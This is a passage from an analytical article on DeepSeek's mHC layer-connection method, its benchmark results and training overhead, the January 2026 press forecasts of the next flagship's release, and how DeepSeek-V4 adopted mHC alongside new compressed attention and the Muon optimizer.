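| Round 1, rows | 0.727, 0.273 | 0.308, 0.692 | 1, 1 | 1.035, 0.965 |
| Round 2, after both steps | 0.713, 0.287 | 0.293, 0.707 | 1, 1 | 1.006, 0.994 |

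The column sums are off by 3.5% after one round and 0.6% after two. The entries are approaching 0.71 on the diagonal and 0.29 elsewhere.

Some matrices settle more slowly. Each round ends by rescaling the rows, so the row sums are right and any remaining error is in the columns, which affect the gradients. DeepSeek found that these errors were small at a single connection but accumulated across the whole 27B model, where the gain peaked at about 1.6. That is well above the theoretical ideal, but almost 2,000 times smaller than the peak with HC.

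In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) looked at these errors more closely in smaller models. Taking exponentials can make some entries in a matrix far larger than others, and in about 28% of the cases they measured, the largest entry was at least ten trillion times the smallest. Twenty rounds may not be enough for such a matrix. Some column sums were off by up to 100% at a single connection and up to 220% across a network of 24 layers. Yang and Gao argued that this could make larger models unstable, and proposed building each matrix as a weighted average of the 24 ways to reorder four streams, which makes it doubly stochastic without any rounds.

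The paper's measurements show that mHC enforces its constraint only loosely, but the danger is limited. As long as each row of a four-by-four matrix sums to 1, its entries add up to 4, and so do the entries of any product of such matrices. Because no entry is negative, no column can sum to more than 4. The gain therefore cannot exceed 4 even when the procedure converges badly, whereas HC sets no limit on the gain.

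### Tests at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters

DeepSeek tested mHC on mixture-of-experts models of three sizes. Their designs were based on V3, with its compressed KV cache, shared experts, and the method for balancing experts that DeepSeek had published in August 2024. DeepSeek trained the 3B model on 39 billion tokens, the 9B model on 105 billion and the 27B model on 262 billion. It trained a second 3B model on about a trillion tokens to check whether mHC's advantage would last through a longer run.

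At 27 billion parameters, the final loss was 0.021 lower with mHC than with ordinary residual connections. That sounds tiny, but it corresponds to a perplexity about 2% lower, and the model also did better on all eight of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported:

| Benchmark, 27B models | Ordinary | HC | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading and calculating from a text) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
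| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement came from ByteDance's HC. On average, HC scored 3.6 points more than the ordinary model, and mHC added another 0.9. HC did this despite its unstable training, and it slightly beat mHC on MATH. On several tests, the difference between HC and mHC is small enough that it could be chance, since the table gives one score per model and no margins of error. Zhu and colleagues had left some benchmarks out of their analysis because scores changed by more than 20% between neighbouring stages of the same training run.

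The case for mHC over HC therefore depends more on stability than on test scores. At 27 billion parameters, an unstable run still produced a good model. A developer can't count on that in a run that costs millions of dollars, because a sudden rise in loss may mean returning to an earlier copy of the model and losing days of work.

Yang and Gao's experiments, done outside DeepSeek, support this. They trained models of three sizes, all much smaller than DeepSeek's, on two collections of web text. At the smallest size, HC and mHC improved on ordinary connections by about the same amount. At the largest, only mHC still improved on them. On one collection, the loss was 3.248 for HC, 3.242 for ordinary connections and 3.198 for mHC, and the results on the other were similar.

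Whether the benefit would carry over to a flagship was harder to judge, because outsiders had no published results for anything near that scale. DeepSeek found that the advantage over ordinary connections shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters. But V3 has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest test model and was trained on 56 times as many tokens (14.8 trillion, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*).

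### The cost in training time

HC needs little extra arithmetic, but it moves far more data. A chip must fetch numbers from memory before calculating with them, and four streams mean four times as many to fetch and store between layers. ByteDance's own team acknowledged the problem in *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which proposed splitting the ordinary vector into parts instead of copying it. This saves memory but keeps only part of HC's benefit.

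DeepSeek kept the full-width streams and rewrote the software around them. Much of the saving came from combining kernels, the small programs that run on a chip. Separate kernels each read their inputs from memory and write their results back, but when one kernel runs several steps, the intermediate results can stay on the chip. For the step that mixes the streams and adds the layer's output, DeepSeek cut the traffic from 25 vectors per token to 9. The 20 rounds of normalisation also run inside a single kernel. Memory traffic remained the main obstacle to using more streams, and *xHC* (Zhang, 2026) later presented a variant designed to reduce it.

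The streams also take up memory during training. Normally the software keeps the intermediate results of each layer until it has calculated the gradients. DeepSeek instead discards most of those that mHC produces and recalculates them when needed, saving the streams only at the start of each block of layers. For a 30-layer model with four streams, storing the streams at every layer would take up 120 vectors per token. With blocks of five layers, DeepSeek's formula gives a peak of 54, with 24 for the saved streams and 30 for the block being recalculated. The recalculation takes fairly little compute because it skips the attention and expert computations.

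The last problem was communication between chips. Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers place different layers on different chips and pass the results along. With four streams, the chips have to pass four times as much data. For V3, DeepSeek had developed a schedule called DualPipe, in which chips calculate with one batch of data while they send another. It extended this schedule for mHC so that much of the additional communication happens while the chips are calculating.

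With all of this in place, mHC with four streams added 6.7% to training time. On a 57-day run like V3's, that would add roughly four days and $370,000. In exchange, the developer gets a better model from the same text. mHC does not make processing a given amount of text cheaper, which was easy to miss in coverage such as The Star's *DeepSeek touts new training method as China pushes AI efficiency* (2026). It can save money only if the developer uses the improvement to train a smaller model or to train for less time.

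### What the paper revealed about DeepSeek's plans

The paper does not name a coming model or give a date. The closest it comes is the hope, at the end of the abstract, that mHC will "suggest promising directions for the evolution of foundational models", which is a common way to end an abstract. DeepSeek tested the method by training new models with mHC from the start, and did not show how to add it to a finished one. This was one more reason to expect a new V-series base model rather than an R2.

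Two brief remarks about training inside the company are better evidence of DeepSeek's intentions. DeepSeek attributes the 6.7% figure to "in-house large-scale training", and after the tests at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters it adds that large-scale in-house experiments had confirmed the results. The second remark implies that by the end of December 2025 DeepSeek had used mHC in training runs that it did not describe, probably with larger models. That made it considerably more likely that mHC would appear in the next flagship.

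The engineering supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek wrote special kernels, worked out how much memory to save, and adapted the schedule it had used for V3. This work is mainly useful in very large runs, and a team that only wanted to demonstrate the idea could have accepted slower training at 27 billion parameters. The evidence is limited, because Yuan and colleagues had also designed Native Sparse Attention around the hardware, and DeepSeek did not use the published version of that method.

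Many readers paid attention to the author list, which has 19 names. Liang Wenfeng's comes last, where research teams often put the senior member. His earlier papers show that his name was hardly a sign of a product.

These details gave little help in predicting when the next flagship would be released. DeepSeek did not disclose how large its in-house models were, when it had trained them or what they were for. They could have been early versions of the flagship, or trials to decide whether to use mHC in it.

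## The predictions of January 2026 and the missed February date

On 2 January 2026, two days after the mHC paper came out, Bloomberg wrote that such publications from DeepSeek "have foreshadowed the release of major models in the past". In the same article, which The Star reprinted, Bloomberg described growing anticipation for DeepSeek's next flagship, "widely dubbed the R2", and said it was expected at the Spring Festival in February, but did not name anyone who expected it then. The Spring Festival is China's Lunar New Year holiday, and the new year fell on 17 February.

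The article included a short comment from Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu, analysts at Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence. They wrote that R2 could launch "in the next few months" and had "potential to upend the global AI sector again", despite Google's recent gains.

Lea and Lyu did not mention mHC in the printed comment. They pointed to the low cost of Chinese models and to LiveBench, a ranking of language models where Chinese models held two of the top 15 places and Google's Gemini 3 had entered the top three in November. Two places out of 15 was respectable for an industry short of chips, but it gave little reason to expect the next Chinese model to lead the field, so the case for an upheaval depended mostly on price. Nothing in the comment depended on the paper, but Bloomberg printed it in an article about mHC, just after the remark about foreshadowing, so readers could easily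 conclude that the new method was the reason to expect an upheaval.

### Other forecasts in early January

The South China Morning Post presented mHC as part of DeepSeek's push to make its models more cost-effective, in a story excerpted in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek kicks off 2026 with paper signalling push to train bigger models* (2026). The newspaper also spoke to Florian Brand, a PhD researcher at Trier University. According to MEXC's *DeepSeek Introduces mHC Architecture to Improve Large Model Training*, a repost of another site's summary, Brand said that DeepSeek's papers often indicate which models are coming, and that DeepSeek had also published R1's paper before launching the model. DeepSeek did not publish R1's paper first, but the error may come from the summary rather than from Brand.

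Dataconomy linked the paper to a product more directly, writing that mHC "could serve as the technological framework" for R2. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research told Business Insider that V4 was more likely than a standalone R2. That view was consistent with DeepSeek having moved reasoning into the V-series in 2025. Lian Jye Su of Omdia, another research firm, told Business Insider that rival laboratories might develop their own versions of the method.

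By 4 January, the Chinese outlet TMTPost had wrongly attributed the expected date to DeepSeek. Its article *DeepSeek Unveils New AI Development Method in Research Paper* (2026) reported that "DeepSeek said" R2 was expected to launch around the Lunar New Year. The article closely follows Bloomberg's, but Bloomberg had not attributed the date to anyone, and DeepSeek had not announced one.

### From a paper to a product

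MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Signals Next AI Model Direction With New Training Research* sets out the argument more fully than most of the coverage. It makes three observations:

- DeepSeek's papers had often foreshadowed the architecture of its later models.
- Liang Wenfeng was the last author of this paper and had uploaded it himself, as he had done with the V3 and R1 papers.
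- DeepSeek had released R1 just before a national holiday in January 2025, and the same holiday was approaching again.

Based on these, the magazine reported industry speculation that a major model update might come "in the coming weeks", but noted that DeepSeek had not announced a launch timeline.

The precedents made it likely that the next base model would use mHC or something close to it, but the lags of three to eleven months in 2024 suggested a release in spring at the earliest.

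MEXC takes the argument about Liang further, claiming that the papers he uploads relate to DeepSeek's top models, while other researchers upload supporting studies. But DeepSeek issued the V3 and R1 papers as part of the models' launches, whereas the mHC paper came with no model. Liang's name also appears on papers fairly often. Leiphone's *梁文锋狙击战*, a Chinese article from September 2026, counts 11 in three years, far more than the number of new flagships DeepSeek released in that time.

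The holiday argument relied mainly on R1, which came out nine days before the Lunar New Year of 2025. China has seven public holidays a year, so nearly one release in five would fall in the ten days before a holiday by chance. Even if DeepSeek does like to release models before holidays, the holiday need not be the Lunar New Year. V3.2-Exp came out two days before the National Day holiday in October 2025.

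DeepSeek also published so often that a new paper was little indication of when its next model would arrive. By early March 2026 it had followed mHC with an updated R1 paper, a paper on a lookup memory called Engram, a second version of its model for reading text from images, and DualPath, a system for faster inference on long agent tasks. In Recode China AI's *DeepSeek's Next Move*, written in about early March, the newsletter's author predicted that V4 would combine mHC and Engram with the sparse attention of V3.2, and saw no reason why DeepSeek would leave out DualPath, which had appeared just before the newsletter went out. With so many papers to draw on, forecasters were likely to get some components right even if DeepSeek's papers were not generally a reliable guide to its next model.

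### Four claims and how to test them

None of the three observations is relevant to the model's name or gives much reason to expect a market shock. Some of the forecast's four claims are also easier to test than others.

| Claim | Wording in early January 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Component | mHC "could serve as the technological framework" (Dataconomy) | A flagship with a different kind of connection between layers |
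| Name | "widely dubbed the R2" (Bloomberg, in The Star) | A flagship with another name |
| Date | "around the Spring Festival in February" (Bloomberg) | No flagship by early March |
| Date | "in the next few months" (Lea and Lyu) | No flagship by early summer |
| Effect | "potential to upend the global AI sector again" (Lea and Lyu) | Nothing, if taken literally |

The predicted component and name are easy to check because DeepSeek normally documents its flagships in detail. The February date is nearly as easy to check, since "around the Spring Festival", even read generously, extends only to the Lantern Festival, which traditionally closes the celebrations and fell on 3 March.

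Lea and Lyu's wording is harder to test. Saying that a model "could" launch within a few months and has "potential" to upend an industry allows for a later launch or one with little effect. They gave no probability for either claim, so we can't measure how wrong a quiet launch would have made them. A stronger claim could be tested, such as that R2 would cause a shock comparable to the one in January 2025, when Nvidia's stock fell 17% in a day. Many readers probably understood the comment that way, since the word "again" refers to that shock.

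The forecast also combined several uncertain claims, so it was much less likely to come true than any one of them. Suppose someone had given mHC an 80% chance of being in the model, the name R2 50%, a February release 40% and a major upheaval 20%. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them coming true would have been about 3%. These percentages are only illustrative, and the claims were not fully independent.

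### The mistake about training costs

Much of the coverage credited mHC with a benefit it does not have. Bloomberg wrote that DeepSeek had designed it to reduce "the computational and energy demands" of training, and attributed the claim to the paper's authors. TMTPost repeated the claim. MEXC reported that the method worked "without added computational cost" and needed only minimal changes to infrastructure.

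*mHC* reports that its method increases training time by 6.7% over ordinary residual connections but lowers the loss. Energy use should also rise, since the same chips run for longer. In the paper's conclusion, "energy" refers to the strength of the signals inside the network, not electricity. The method also required substantial changes to infrastructure.

The confusion probably arose because DeepSeek compared mHC with both ordinary connections and HC, and some of mHC's savings are relative to a simple implementation of HC. An ordinary residual connection requires a chip to read or write three vectors per token at each layer, while HC with four streams requires about 34. DeepSeek's software greatly reduced this traffic, but the step that mixes the streams and adds the layer's output still moves nine vectors, three times as many as the whole ordinary connection. A reader who missed which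 method DeepSeek was comparing with could mistake a smaller increase over ordinary connections for a saving.

An article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described the technique as a way to reduce memory and compute demands, but then quoted DeepSeek's finding of "negligible computational overhead", which means the technique adds a small amount of computation.

PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Takes a Shot at AI Cost Structure* makes a better case for a saving. Developers of large models sometimes waste computing power when they have to extend a training run or restart a failed one, and a more stable method could avoid some of that waste. This is a good reason to choose mHC over HC, which became unstable in DeepSeek's largest test. But few developers were training flagships with HC, and ordinary connections were stable in the same test. DeepSeek had also reported that V3, which has ordinary connections,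 completed its training without an irrecoverable jump in loss or a return to an earlier copy, so mHC would have had no such restarts to prevent there.

A shorter run could still save money, but only if the developer cut training steps by more than about 6.3% and still matched the ordinary model. That may well be possible, since ByteDance had reported much faster convergence with HC, but DeepSeek did not report such a saving.

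The mistake made the forecast of an upheaval look better supported than it was. Investors had panicked in January 2025 because DeepSeek appeared to have made good AI cheaply. If mHC had cut training costs, the paper would have been direct evidence that the next model might cause the same alarm. A method that improves quality for a small extra cost is useful to a developer but gives investors little reason to expect lower demand for chips.

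### V4 enters the reports

On 9 January, two people with direct knowledge of DeepSeek's plans told The Information that the company would launch its next flagship "in the coming weeks". The Information called the model V4, the successor to V3. A Reuters summary published by CGTN (2026) gave the planned launch date as mid-February. The sources said DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 could outperform Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models at coding. They also said it had become much better at handling very long coding prompts. Reuters could not verify the report.

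These sources claimed to know the company's plans, so they were more useful on the model's timing and name than anyone drawing inferences from a research paper. The claim about coding was weaker, because employees had run the tests and nobody outside the company could repeat them.

On 10 December 2025, The Information cited six people who said that DeepSeek was developing its next flagship with several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. They said smugglers had brought the chips into the country. This report came out before the mHC paper, and three weeks before Bloomberg treated the paper as a sign of a major new model.

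On 15 January, the South China Morning Post was already reporting speculation that both V4 and R2 might be late, in a story The Star reprinted as *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release*. DeepSeek declined to comment on the reported Lunar New Year launch. The company had denied two rumoured dates for R2 in 2025, so its silence was perhaps a slight sign that the February plan was real, although a company may have many reasons not to comment.

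The newspaper also quoted Zhang Ruiwang, an information systems architect in Beijing, who did not expect a new model to stun the world as R1 had. Zhang thought it more important for a Chinese company to deliver advances that bring AI to everyone. In March, Recode China AI also described another "DeepSeek moment" as nearly impossible. R1's success had pushed Chinese rivals such as Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu to work harder, and Alibaba and ByteDance were building frontier models too, so even a very good V4 would face strong competition. Recode China AI still expected V4 to be among the best open models and perhaps to narrow the gap with the leading closed ones.

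### MODEL1

Around 20 January, the first anniversary of R1's release, developers noticed an unfamiliar name, "MODEL1", in the public code of FlashMLA, DeepSeek's library of kernels for calculating attention. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4*, reported 28 mentions of the name across 114 files. It appeared alongside "V32", the label for V3.2, which suggested that MODEL1 was a separate model.

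In the code, MODEL1 differed from V3.2 in its KV cache layout, its handling of sparse attention and its decoding of 8-bit numbers. Each of its cache entries held 512 numbers, compared with 576 in V3.2. In V3 and V3.2, 512 of the 576 numbers encode a token's compressed content and the other 64 encode its position in the text, so the change suggested that DeepSeek had redesigned how its attention mechanism encodes position. An ordinary update trained on the same architecture would not need such changes.

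This was better evidence of a new flagship than the mHC paper, because DeepSeek had written the software to run a particular model and anyone could inspect the code. FlashMLA also supported Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which is consistent with The Information's report about smuggled ones. But developers outside China could use Blackwell legally, so DeepSeek may have added the support for them.

The code could not show whether the model would use mHC, because FlashMLA performs the attention calculation inside a layer, while mHC governs the connections between layers. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) mentions speculation among developers that DeepSeek might include both mHC and Engram, but links it to the recent papers. The code also did not contain a release date. The subtitle of Gülen's article presents the discovery as a sign of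 a mid-February launch, but that date came from the earlier leak.

### February, March and April

The Lunar New Year passed on 17 February without a new flagship. The Financial Times then reported, citing sources, that DeepSeek would release V4 in the first week of March, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026). The sources described a multimodal model that could generate text, images and video, and said DeepSeek had worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to make it run well on their latest hardware. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China's AI ambitions against US rivals* narrowed the expected release to the days before the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of China's parliament and its political advisory body, which began on 4 March.

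That day the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *Silicon Valley's Uproar Elevates DeepSeek*, asked where the model was and referred to the "false rumors" of a Lunar New Year launch. The rumours were wrong about when the model would appear, but The Information's sources may have accurately described a planned February release that was later delayed.

DeepSeek did not release V4 that week, and on 14 March a news item listed in *DeepSeekV4*, from the Chinese outlet DoNews, gave April as the new date. DoNews expected DeepSeek to release V4 alongside a new model in Tencent's Hunyuan series. It too thought DeepSeek's papers had given early signs of what was coming. On 3 April The Information wrote that the launch was likely "in the next few weeks".

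In early April, DeepSeek had still made no official announcement. On 9 April, The Standard's *Waiting for DeepSeek new model to test Chinas AI ambitions* described V4 as "nowhere in sight". The next day, CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) cited a report by the Chinese outlet Chuangzhiji that Liang had told staff to expect a launch in late April. DeepSeek released the model on 24 April, 66 days after the Lunar New Year.

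| Date of report | Stated basis | Expected release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | None given (Bloomberg, in The Star) | Around 17 February |
| 9 January | Two people with direct knowledge (The Information, with the date from Reuters) | Mid-February |
| 2 March | People familiar with the matter (Financial Times, in TechNode) | That week |
| 14 March | Unnamed sources (DoNews) | April |
| 3 April | None given in the article's opening lines (The Information) | The next few weeks |
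| 10 April | Liang's message to staff (Chuangzhiji, in CnTechPost) | Late April |

The success of the April reports is less impressive than it looks, because if the press keeps naming new release dates, one will eventually be right. The last report still deserves some credit because it attributed its date to a specific person and, two weeks in advance, was right to within about a week. That accuracy came from people who apparently knew the schedule, not from the mHC paper.

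The Financial Times's sources were wrong about the release week and about images and video, since V4 remained a language model. They correctly said that DeepSeek had worked with Chinese chipmakers, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* (2026) confirmed from other reporting.

Commentators were still reading meaning into DeepSeek's release dates when V4 finally came out. The Next Web called the timing deliberate because the model came about a year after R1, though the actual gap was 15 months.

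### Why V4 came later than expected

DeepSeek had never announced a release date for V4, so the model was late only by the dates that unnamed people had given to the press. DeepSeek did not publicly explain the wait. Some of the reported reasons concern the failure to produce a new flagship in 2025, and others concern the slip from February to April 2026.

For the first period, an account from inside the company now adds to the earlier reports of failed training on Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* includes a translation of reporting by AI Emergence, a brand of the Chinese outlet 36Kr, whose sources described a relatively serious training failure in mid-2025. One source said that DeepSeek had to adapt to different chips at the time and that staff disagreed about the direction of training. Liang had also made his own demands, and the people who had to carry them out struggled to reach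 a compromise. This account also relies on anonymous sources, but it fits the 2025 reports about Huawei's chips and Liang's dissatisfaction with R2.

The usual explanation for V4's delay in 2026 is that DeepSeek was working to make it run on Chinese chips. Bloomberg reported in The Edge Singapore's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* that Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, called the delay a sign of a strategic shift towards China's own chip industry. The Information had reported on 3 April that V4 would be able to run on Huawei's latest chips. According to The Next Web, DeepSeek also did not give Nvidia or AMD early access to the model, although developers normally let the big American chipmakers tune their software before a launch.

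That makes the chip explanation plausible. A finished model can still need weeks of work to run quickly on unfamiliar hardware, because engineers have to rewrite and test the kernels. But a state-linked account had an interest in presenting a delay as a patriotic choice, and it could equally have been hiding that the model was not good enough in February. Published reports do not establish how much of the roughly ten-week delay was spent on adapting the model to the chips and how much on improving the model.

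Shortages may have slowed the work in both periods. In its January story, the South China Morning Post mentioned a worldwide shortage of memory chips and the American restrictions on advanced processors. AI Emergence's sources said DeepSeek had postponed training a model to generate images and video mainly because it was short of computing power and cash. On 17 April, a week before V4 came out, The Information reported that DeepSeek was seeking outside investment for the first time. Until then DeepSeek had relied on High-Flyer's money, and AI Emergence's sources said it now needed more to train larger models and keep its researchers.

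## DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026 and its use of mHC

DeepSeek released V4 as a preview on 24 April 2026, 114 days after the mHC paper. The new flagship used mHC with the same settings as the paper's test models. But V4's biggest change was to its attention, a change the paper gave no sign of, and its training became unstable despite mHC.

### The preview and the full releases

V4 came in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. V4-Pro is about 2.4 times the size of V3, and V4-Flash is less than half V3's size. Both accept up to a million tokens, about eight times V3.2's limit. Song reported in *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system* that most Chinese models could handle 128,000 to 256,000. DeepSeek published the weights of both versions. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 preview now available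 with open source access* (2026) describes Pro as the version for demanding work and Flash as the one for tighter budgets.

Each version of V4 can answer immediately or reason first, and users can choose between two levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek created these levels during reinforcement learning by varying the penalty for long answers and the length of text allowed. At the higher level, the software also adds an instruction to reason as thoroughly as possible. V3.1 had already combined both modes in one model, and V4 left even less need for a separate R2.

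DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Flash on 31 July. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported that it came slightly after DeepSeek's mid-July target and without V4-Pro. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had retrained the model but kept the preview's structure and size. So mHC stayed in the model, and the better agent skills that DeepSeek advertised came from training rather than a new architecture. Microsoft's catalogue page *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* lists this version as the replacement for the preview.

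DeepSeek (2026) announced the full V4-Pro on 13 August, again stressing agent work, and introduced API prices 50% lower outside peak hours. *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, gives the same date. The April date matters more for the January forecasts because anyone could download and run V4 from then on.

### The same method in a much larger model

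The table compares V4 with the largest model that DeepSeek tested in *mHC*.

| | 27B test model | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 27 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 4.1 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 262 billion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Layers | 30 | 43 | 61 |
| Numbers in each vector | 2,560 | 4,096 | 7,168 |
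| Residual streams | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rounds of normalisation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Attention | V2's compressed form | Two new forms | Two new forms |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Mostly Muon | Mostly Muon |

V4 constrains its mixing matrices to be doubly stochastic, as the test models did, and approximates this with 20 rounds of normalisation. At each connection, V4 computes 24 numbers for mHC, which matches the paper's formulas for four streams (16 entries for the mixing matrix, four read weights and four write weights). DeepSeek therefore adopted mHC essentially as published, much as it had adopted DeepSeekMoE and its load-balancing method.

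V4-Pro has about 59 times as many parameters as the biggest test model, and it trained on about 126 times as many tokens. It also has twice as many layers, which matters because mHC is meant to stop small gains from multiplying across layers. With two connections per layer, a signal in V4-Pro passes through 122 mixing matrices. An average gain of 1.14 per matrix would produce a total gain of about 2,600 in the test model but about 8.8 million in V4-Pro, so using unconstrained Hyper-Connections at that depth would have been a serious risk.

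DeepSeek changed some of the engineering around mHC for V4. It had trained the paper's models entirely with AdamW, a standard optimizer. In V4, it kept AdamW for mHC's fixed biases and scaling factors but trained mHC's other weights with Muon, a newer optimizer.

DeepSeek also made the calculation of the 24 numbers exactly repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. When a chip divides a small calculation among several processors, that order can vary from run to run. Its software stores the partial results separately and then adds them in a fixed order. If the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can repeat the run exactly and look for the cause.

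### What the 6.7% figure suggests

DeepSeek reports a 6.7% time overhead for mHC in V4, the same figure as in the mHC paper. It also describes the same three ways of limiting that overhead: fused kernels, recomputing intermediate results, and an adapted DualPipe schedule.

For V4, DeepSeek defines the figure more narrowly, as a share of the "overlapped 1F1B pipeline stage". During 1F1B ("one forward, one backward"), each group of chips alternates between running one batch through its layers and calculating gradients for another, while data moves between the groups. The schedule also has phases in which the pipeline fills and empties, so the overhead for an entire run could be slightly different.

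One explanation for the match is that the paper's "in-house large-scale training" was an early run of V4, or at least took place on the system DeepSeek was building for V4. This is an inference, since DeepSeek has not said which model it measured. The percentage should vary from model to model, because the work of moving the streams grows in proportion to the vector's width, while most of a layer's own computation grows faster. Measurements on two different models would probably not agree to a tenth of a percentage point.

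The same reasoning also weakens the inference. V4-Pro does about 50% more computation per layer than V4-Flash relative to its width, so mHC should slow it down proportionally less, yet DeepSeek gives a single figure for both. DeepSeek may have measured the slowdown once, on one large model, and repeated the number in April, since it refers readers to the mHC paper for the details. That model could have been V4-Pro or an experimental model with V3's attention.

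Training time provides separate evidence that DeepSeek had chosen mHC for V4 by the end of December. V4-Pro uses 1.3 times as many parameters per token as V3 and trained on 2.2 times as many tokens, so it needed roughly three times the computation. That would have taken about 170 days on V3's chips at V3's speed, but the preview came only 114 days after the paper. DeepSeek probably had more or faster chips by then, so the calculation does not prove that the run began before the paper came out. But The Information's sources said in early January that DeepSeek planned to launch V4 within weeks, and a model of this size could hardly have been that close to release unless its training was well advanced. DeepSeek was therefore probably already training V4 with mHC when it published the method.

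### Two kinds of compressed attention

V4's best-known savings come from two new forms of attention, not from mHC. DeepSeek used these in alternating layers after the first two layers. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation that V3.2 would need to produce each new token, and 10% of the KV cache.

Compressed Sparse Attention merges the cached information for every four tokens into one entry. Each entry is a weighted average whose weights the network learns to set, and it also draws on the previous four tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. The lightning indexer that DeepSeek introduced with V3.2-Exp then scores the entries, and V4-Pro attends only to the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. A text of a million tokens has 250,000 entries, so the model uses about 0.4% of them at each step.

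Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and skips the selection step. This reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them. These layers roughly provide a coarse view of the whole text, while the other layers retrieve details from a few places.

Both forms also attend to the latest 128 tokens without compression. A token can't use the compressed entry for its own group, because that entry would include tokens that come after it. Without the uncompressed window, it would miss the tokens just before it, which are often the most relevant.

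V4's cache shrinks to 10% of V3.2's mostly because it stores fewer entries. Half the layers store one entry for every four tokens and the other half store one for every 128, an average of roughly 13 entries per 100 tokens, compared with 100 in V3.2. V4's entries are also smaller, with 512 numbers instead of 576.

Entries of 512 numbers had already appeared in January, in the public code for the unidentified MODEL1. MODEL1 was therefore probably V4, and outsiders could learn more about V4's attention from that code than from the mHC paper. DeepSeek's older research was also useful, because V4 has versions of all three parts of Native Sparse Attention, the February 2025 design. However, V4 selects among the compressed entries, whereas the earlier method returned to the original tokens. V4-Flash trained with full attention for its first trillion tokens and V4-Pro for longer, and DeepSeek switched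 to sparse attention when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens.

The savings depend heavily on the length of the text. In a short conversation, V4-Pro probably needs more computation than V3.2, because attention accounts for little of the total and V4-Pro uses about a third more parameters per token. A comparison at a million tokens favours V4, because V3.2 officially supported only 128,000. mHC slightly increases the computation at any length and doesn't affect the KV cache.

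### Muon and the rest of the training

Nothing in the paper had suggested that DeepSeek would also change its optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. AdamW sets the size of each parameter's change separately, while Muon, which researchers outside DeepSeek introduced in 2024, treats each grid of weights as a whole. A proposed change to a grid is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the others, and Muon evens out these strengths.

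DeepSeek does this in ten steps. The first eight bring the strengths close to 1, and the last two bring them almost exactly to 1 by replacing each strength s with 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵. If a strength is still 0.8 after the first eight steps, the ninth makes it 0.996 and the tenth brings it to within about a hundred-thousandth of 1. DeepSeek chose Muon because training converged faster and was more stable with it.

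Much of the remaining design came from older DeepSeek models. Each layer has one shared expert plus 256 small ones in V4-Flash or 384 in V4-Pro, and six of the small ones process each token. A learned router chooses the six, except in the first three layers, where a fixed rule assigns experts to each token in the vocabulary. DeepSeek balanced the load across experts with the adjustable bonuses that Wang and colleagues had proposed in 2024, and kept their step of 0.001.

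After this main training, DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialist models for different fields. It then combined their skills in a single model through distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities its teachers would give each token. Distillation replaced the stage where V3.2 was trained on several kinds of task together with reinforcement learning. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model itself scored answers against written criteria, much as in the April 2025 work on reward models.

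V4 combines ideas from several of DeepSeek's papers with others that were new in V4 or came from outside the company. It does not include Engram, the lookup memory that some forecasters had also expected.

### No measurement of mHC at full scale

DeepSeek did not publish a comparison of V4 with an otherwise identical model that had ordinary residual connections, understandably, since that would have meant training a second flagship. Without it, the best evidence for mHC's benefit still comes from the much smaller models in the paper.

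The closest substitute for a test of mHC's own effect on V4 is DeepSeek's comparison of base models, which it tested before training them to reason or follow instructions. V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks, although it uses about a third as many parameters per token. DeepSeek credits the improvement to the architecture, better data and improved training together. V4-Flash trained on about twice as many tokens as V3.2, which would have helped it with or without mHC.

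Seven of the benchmarks also appear in the mHC paper:

| Benchmark | Gain from mHC at 27B | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | +7.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
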